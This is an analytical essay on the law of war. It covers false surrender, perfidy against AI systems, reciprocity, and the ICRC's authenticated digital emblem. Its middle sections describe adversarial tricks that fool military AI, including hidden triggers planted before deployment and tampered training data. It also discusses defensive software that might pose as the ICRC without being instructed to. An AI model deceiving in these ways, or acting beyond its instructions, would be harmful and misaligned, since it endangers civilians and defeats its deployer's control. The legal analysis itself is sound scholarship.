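Suppose that one false surrender in three harms an enemy, and that a court is equally likely to convict the person responsible in every case the law covers. Extending the law to cover failed attempts as well then triples the expected penalty for trying. This could deter someone who plans to survive, but not someone who expects to die in the attempt. It also depends on whether governments will prosecute their own side. Uribe said that the man who wore the Red Cross bib would face no official sanction.

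By Tsebelis's argument, a harsher penalty for false surrender might lead soldiers to check white flags less carefully without making false surrender rarer. But soldiers may keep checking carefully because their lives are at stake, and if they didn't, fewer dangerous checks would still be a benefit.

### When each side needs the other to obey

Courts reach few offenders, so protective rules often depend on the parties' own interests. The political scientist James Morrow, in a draft chapter for the IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, argues that the laws of war must be self-enforcing because countries at war have no higher authority to appeal to. Obeying must be each side's best response to the other's conduct, and both sides must understand the rule the same way. Morrow finds that states have generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons, but limits on attacking civilians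 have generally failed, and the rules on prisoners of war have worked in some cases but not in others.

Suppose an army can gain 5 by faking a surrender once, after which neither side accepts the other's surrenders. Being able to surrender safely is worth 1 to that army in each later battle. If there is always a 90% chance of another battle, the army can expect nine more, so faking a surrender would lose it 9 to gain 5, and it does better not to. If the chance is 80%, it can expect only four more, so it gains more than it loses by faking.

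Reciprocity weakens near the end of a war, partly because a side facing defeat has little reason to obey rules that guarantee it will lose, while the winner no longer fears retaliation (Benvenisti and Cohen, 2014, *War is Governance*). Soldiers may also mistake an accident for a deliberate violation and respond in kind. In the Second World War, British commandos tied up some German soldiers during a raid. Hitler ordered British prisoners tied up in retaliation, and Britain then shackled German prisoners.

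When opponents are unequal, the rule may also be worth much less to one of them. If an armed group values safe surrender at only 0.5 per battle, perhaps because the state will prosecute its captured members, it gains more than it loses by faking a surrender, even with nine more battles to come. *Proportionality in Modern Asymmetrical Wars*, published by the Jerusalem think tank JCFA, claims that such groups almost never follow the laws of war and have very little incentive to do so. That is too sweeping for Colombia, where FARC worked with the ICRC because the relationship was useful to it.

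Reciprocity is especially weak against the use of human shields. An army that stops sparing shields mainly harms civilians whom the enemy has already chosen to endanger, so threatening to do so gives the enemy little reason to change. Threatening to stop accepting surrenders is more effective because it puts the enemy's own soldiers at risk.

States sometimes obey these rules even when their enemies don't. Benvenisti and Cohen explain that governments and commanders need to control their own troops, and an international rule makes that easier even if the enemy ignores it. This could help explain why American soldiers in Iraq held their fire even after repeated abuses. An AI system that reliably honours protective signals may thus serve its own side's interests, even though an opponent can exploit it.

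### Abuses leave more records than honoured signals

These cases don't show how often fighters abuse protective signals, because investigators write reports about white flags that lead to ambushes but rarely about those that lead to orderly surrenders. The Defense Department found "few examples" of perfidy in the Gulf War, in which coalition forces took tens of thousands of prisoners, so someone who had read only about Khafji would get the wrong idea of how common it was.

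Governments also have reasons to publicise abuses by their enemies. *Iraq Flouting Laws of War, Geneva Conventions* (Garamone, 2003) reports that on 24 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon spokeswoman said Iraq was sending out forces with white flags to lure troops into ambushes. This is one side's allegation, and it includes no count of incidents.

Some abuses never become public, so the records may also leave out successful deceptions. The bib in Colombia became public knowledge only because someone showed photographs to a journalist. If an ambush kills all its targets, the false signal that made it possible may never be recorded.

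Anyone deciding whether to trust a signal needs to know how often it is actually false. Suppose a soldier considers walking into an ambush 20 times as bad as shooting at someone who sincerely wants to surrender. Leaving the law aside, the soldier would refuse a surrender if more than about 5% were false. If the true rate is one in a thousand but publicity makes it seem like one in ten, the soldier will shoot at 999 sincere people for every impostor. A targeting system trained mainly on recorded incidents could make the same mistake, because its data would contain many of the ambushes and few of the surrenders that went smoothly.

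## Can a machine be deceived in the legal sense?

The ambushes at Khafji used signals that any soldier would recognise. Software can also respond to signals that people don't notice. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% confidence, even when they turned the turtle around. In 2019, according to Kwik, the Chinese company Tencent used an image on a roadside screen to switch on passing Teslas' windscreen wipers.

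Neither system was military, so these demonstrations don't show how easily an army could fool an enemy's weapons. But Kwik gives a reason to doubt that military software is much safer. Armies have few labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles, which tempts developers to use public data or outside labour. Both give an enemy more chances to tamper with what the software learns. The Pentagon, for example, has relied on online gig workers to label images for a drone project.

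The side that fires a weapon normally must take precautions to protect civilians. If an enemy's pattern causes the weapon to fire, each side can call the other the attacker, and Kwik worries that neither will take those precautions.

### What the adversary makes the system do

Kwik sorts these tricks by what the adversary wants from them. His "false positive" is the detection of a target that isn't there, and his "false negative" is a failure to detect a real target. Someone testing software that recognises ambulances might use the terms the other way round, because for them a "positive" is an ambulance.

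| Adversary's aim | Kwik's term | Resulting error | Does Kwik treat the adversary as the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the weapon hit the deployer's own forces | Military false positive | Missed deception: the system accepts false signs that its own side is hostile | Yes |
| Make it hit civilians | Civilian false positive | Induced harm | Yes |
| Make it waste shots on anything else | Agnostic false positive | Missed deception, plus induced harm if it hits civilians | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
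| Hide the adversary's own forces | False negative | Missed deception | Usually not |
| Make it unreliable until the deployer withdraws it | Random drop | Any | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

An adversary can combine these aims, for example by making a turret ignore the adversary's soldiers and fire on its own side. Kwik expects such combinations to be harder to achieve, perhaps requiring a hidden trigger planted in the software before deployment.

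### When responsibility passes to the adversary

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence, and a printed pattern is not violent in itself. Lawyers faced the same problem with cyber operations, which consist of harmless-looking code, and many now classify these operations by their effects. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber warfare, an operation is an attack if it foreseeably injures people or damages objects. Kwik applies this test to tricks against AI, so that an adversary takes on an attacker's duties when it can reasonably foresee that the trick will cause such harm.

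Suppose a pattern would make a turret fire 30 shots at buildings instead of at the adversary's soldiers, and in a busy district one shot in ten would kill a civilian. If using the pattern counts as an attack, the adversary must weigh three expected deaths against the military advantage. It must also take feasible steps to reduce the expected deaths, such as waiting until the streets are emptier. If the pattern is only a countermeasure, like camouflage, the adversary must still take care to spare civilians but doesn't have to weigh expected deaths against military advantage.

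The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding guide from 2020, shifts the attacker's duties from the deployer to a hacker who intends a weapon to strike a chosen target or fire indiscriminately. If the hacker only foresees indiscriminate fire, those duties stay with the deployer. Kwik would shift them in that case too, because even a careful deployer may be unable to detect the pattern before the weapon fires.

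Foreseeability depends partly on timing. Someone who tampers with training data may not know where or when the enemy will use the finished system, so the harm may be too remote to count as foreseeable. The harm is much easier to foresee when the adversary can set off a hidden trigger at a chosen moment.

Under Kwik's test, the deployer must still monitor its systems and make them resilient, but it is responsible only for tricks it could have foreseen and identified. That limit might tempt a deployer to avoid looking for weaknesses. Kwik partly addresses this by suggesting that recklessly approving a model built from unsafe data could itself breach the deployer's duties.

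The test is hard to apply after the event. The adversary can remove the pattern, and usually only the deployer has the records needed to work out what went wrong. The deployer also has an interest in blaming the adversary. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique, since a precise trigger implies that someone wanted that precise result. Kwik accepts, though, that the test mainly helps people who want to obey the law. It would do little to restrain an insurgent who wants the turret to kill villagers.

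### Must someone believe the signal?

Perfidy raises a different problem because the ban in Article 37 is about trust. It covers acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" that the law requires protection. The "adversary" is the side being deceived, which in the convoy scenario means the defenders and their software.

In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the definition of perfidy as requiring that a human be deceived. On that reading, nobody can deceive a machine, because it only executes its programming. Kwik called this view preliminary and also described an alternative, in which the machine extends its deployer's will and the deployer is deceived. If a human operator calls off a strike because the software wrongly labels a target as protected, the case for finding perfidy is stronger on either view.

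Kwik took a similar approach to human shields. Suppose an adversary makes software detect dozens of civilians on an empty roof, so the software cancels a strike. Kwik's first instinct was that this isn't shielding, because the trick puts no civilian in danger.

Two years later, Kwik joined White and Velenczei in arguing for a broader reading of perfidy in the Lieber Institute essay on the fake convoy. They say that a system relies on a signal, in the sense that matters, if the signal leads it to hold back from an otherwise lawful attack. Their definition of perfidy between AI systems has four parts:

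1. One side simulates a sign of protected status.
2. It designs the deception to exploit the other side's recognition system.
3. The other system responds as the law requires, for example by holding fire.
4. The first side exploits that restraint to harm people.

The people who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system must intend to exploit the protection, so the definition doesn't require a machine to have intentions. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue from the purpose of the ban, which is to keep protective signals reliable enough for armies to honour them. A fake medical signal damages that reliability whether a soldier or a computer receives it.

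The wording of Article 37 is the main obstacle. The three lawyers accept that software doesn't believe or trust anything, and criminal courts are generally wary of stretching the definition of an offence. A court that took "believe" literally could find the people behind the fake convoy not guilty of perfidy while agreeing that they had abused the law.

The broader reading also requires a distinction between perfidy and camouflage. The essay describes a hypothetical transmission that sounds like random noise to people but that the enemy's software classifies as a medical convoy. The lawyers would treat this as perfidy, even though no one has displayed a recognised signal, if the sender engineered the noise to cause this misclassification and exploited it to attack. A pattern that only stops the software from noticing soldiers is closer to ordinary camouflage.

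An army may not know which of these it has done, because it often can't see what label the enemy's software assigned. If the legal test depends on intent and knowledge, it protects an army that honestly thought it was using camouflage, but it also gives a less honest army a reason to avoid learning what the label was.

### What each reading rewards

Suppose a successful fake convoy is worth 5 to a commander, the punishment for perfidy is equivalent to a loss of 60, and one offender in ten is convicted. The expected punishment is 6, which exceeds the gain of 5, so the commander has no incentive to fake a convoy against human guards. If only humans can be deceived in the legal sense, a commander who fools an automated guard gains the full 5 unless some other rule applies, and so would look for roads that only machines defend.

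The defenders could restore the legal deterrent by giving a person the final decision, but this would slow their response. They could also make the software ignore medical signals, as the three lawyers fear. Under the broader reading, the expected punishment is 6 whether a person or software guards the road, so the defenders have one less reason to do either.

If the automated guard can check convoys, its deployer may respond to a heavier punishment for deceivers by checking fewer convoys, which could offset the punishment's effect. This can't happen if the guard always honours the signal, just as it can't with robotaxis that always stop.

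These figures rest on optimistic assumptions about enforcement. If the chance of conviction falls below one in 12, a State gains on balance from faking a convoy under both readings. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect intent to be hard to prove, since a State could claim that its software learned the trick without anyone foreseeing it. Investigators would probably need access to the software and its design history, and a State at war has little reason to provide them.

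### Software that learns to pose as the Red Cross

The choice between the two readings matters less when the deception uses the red cross itself. As Kwik and Wiese explain in their Lieber Institute essay, the prohibition on misusing the emblem is absolute, so it applies even if the misuse deceives nobody. It therefore shouldn't matter whether a person or an AI system sees the emblem. However, lawyers still debate whether the ban covers a misleading domain name, network address or pattern of traffic.

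Because the ban doesn't depend on intent, it also covers a case that worries Kwik and Wiese, in which defensive software might disguise a military network as the ICRC's without being instructed to. The tactic could come from online articles about the ICRC's protection. Some defensive programs can already set up decoys that imitate other systems, so this disguise would need no new ability. White, Kwik and Velenczei exclude such unplanned behaviour from their definition of perfidy, so the disguise could violate the emblem rule without being perfidious.

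Kwik and Wiese think the law probably allows software to pose as a civilian network for purely defensive purposes, much as it allows camouflage. The law on posing as the enemy's own network is disputed. On a narrow reading, it forbids this only in support of an attack, while on a broader reading it also forbids doing so to shield military operations.

If the law prohibited only intentional misuse, a commander could benefit from leaving the software unrestricted and not asking what it might do. Under an absolute ban, the State could not use that excuse, but convicting the commander of a war crime would still require proof of fault. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open how much foresight or recklessness should be enough.

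Kwik and Wiese suggest training defensive software not to imitate particular names, signs and addresses. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult, because such software faces a huge range of situations and possible actions. They also suggest making the emblem itself harder to fake.

### The Authenticated Digital Emblem

The ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM) is a digital signature that marks computer systems belonging to hospitals and aid organisations. ICRC's *Towards a ‘digital emblem’* (2022) compares the underlying certificates to those behind the padlock in a web browser. In outline, it works like this:

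1. An authority confirms that a hospital may use the emblem and signs a certificate for the hospital's cryptographic key.
2. The hospital uses the secret half of that key to sign a statement that a particular server is protected.
3. Anyone considering an attack on the server can fetch the statement and check the signatures using public keys.

An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. Copying the hospital's statement doesn't help either, because it names the hospital's server by its domain name. The rules are still in development. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It requires a check that the emblem was issued for the system displaying it, and some protection against stolen keys, such as a way to cancel them or credentials that soon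 expire.

The check also has to be safe for the attacker. If a hospital could tell when someone was reading its emblem, the emblem would work as an alarm, and attackers would avoid looking at it. The designers therefore want the check to be undetectable. *The Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2026), a talk by ADEM's lead designer, says the project depends on whether attackers are willing to take the signal into account. Unlike a U-boat commander searching a suspicious ship, a hacker could check a digital emblem at almost no risk. As in the inspection game, such low-risk checks should make fakes rarer.

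Letting attackers check for an emblem in secret makes it harder to hold them to account. A hospital could prove that its emblem was available at the time of an attack, but Fainchtein and colleagues note that giving the hospital proof that the attacker had read it would conflict with keeping checks undetectable. An attacker could therefore read the emblem, ignore it and later claim not to have looked.

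ADEM, developed by ETH Zurich, is still a prototype. Linker says its first test with NATO took place during a military exercise in 2025. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have also tested it, and that the phase launched in July 2026 will involve several more years of testing and refinement. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), a research project motivated by the emblem, produced another prototype with formal security proofs. Even if such proofs show that a signature is hard to forge under stated assumptions, an army may not respect it.

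### What a certificate can't prove

A valid signature shows that an authority vouched for a system, but the authority may be lying. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, say that no international body will approve each use of the emblem. As with the painted red cross, the competent authority for each user will decide. A government could therefore certify a military server as a hospital's, or a real hospital could let the army store data on its certified server. Other countries might reject all of that government's certificates, but then its real hospitals would lose the emblem too.

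Such misuse may be hard to discover. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a proposal for marking medical units and wounded soldiers in autonomous warfare, points out that a drone with limited communications might spare a marked target without its operators learning of it. Photographs can document a red cross painted on an ammunition truck, but if a drone cancels a strike without reporting it, nobody may know to investigate. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (July 2026) reported that it was still undecided who would certify humanitarian organisations.

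A missing certificate doesn't prove that a claim is false. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* notes that the emblem creates no new legal protection. A hospital without one therefore remains protected. Some organisations may be unable to afford one, and ETH Board's *Digital emblem for humanitarian law in cyberspace* says that ICRC staff sometimes need to hide their emblem. Suppose 100 networks claim to be medical, 95 of them truthfully, and 60 of the real ones have certificates. Software that ignored every uncertified claim would reject all five impostors and 35 genuine medical networks. A rule that penalized the deployer only for missed deceptions would encourage that design.

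ADEM would also be less useful for the convoy on the highway than for a hospital's server. A drone that sees a truck can't tell which domain name belongs to it. If the truck broadcasts a name and a valid emblem, another truck can broadcast the same ones. The signature would then prove that a protected ambulance exists, but not that this truck is it. Fainchtein and colleagues mention chips attached to physical objects as a possible future extension, though someone could move a chip to another vehicle unless it was hard to remove.

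A person who surrenders has no domain name, and no authority can vouch for a decision that may be only seconds old. Giving every soldier a certificate in advance wouldn't solve this, because it could prove the soldier's identity but not that the soldier had stopped fighting. The Iraqi officer at Khafji who had a pistol in his boot could also have carried a genuine certificate.
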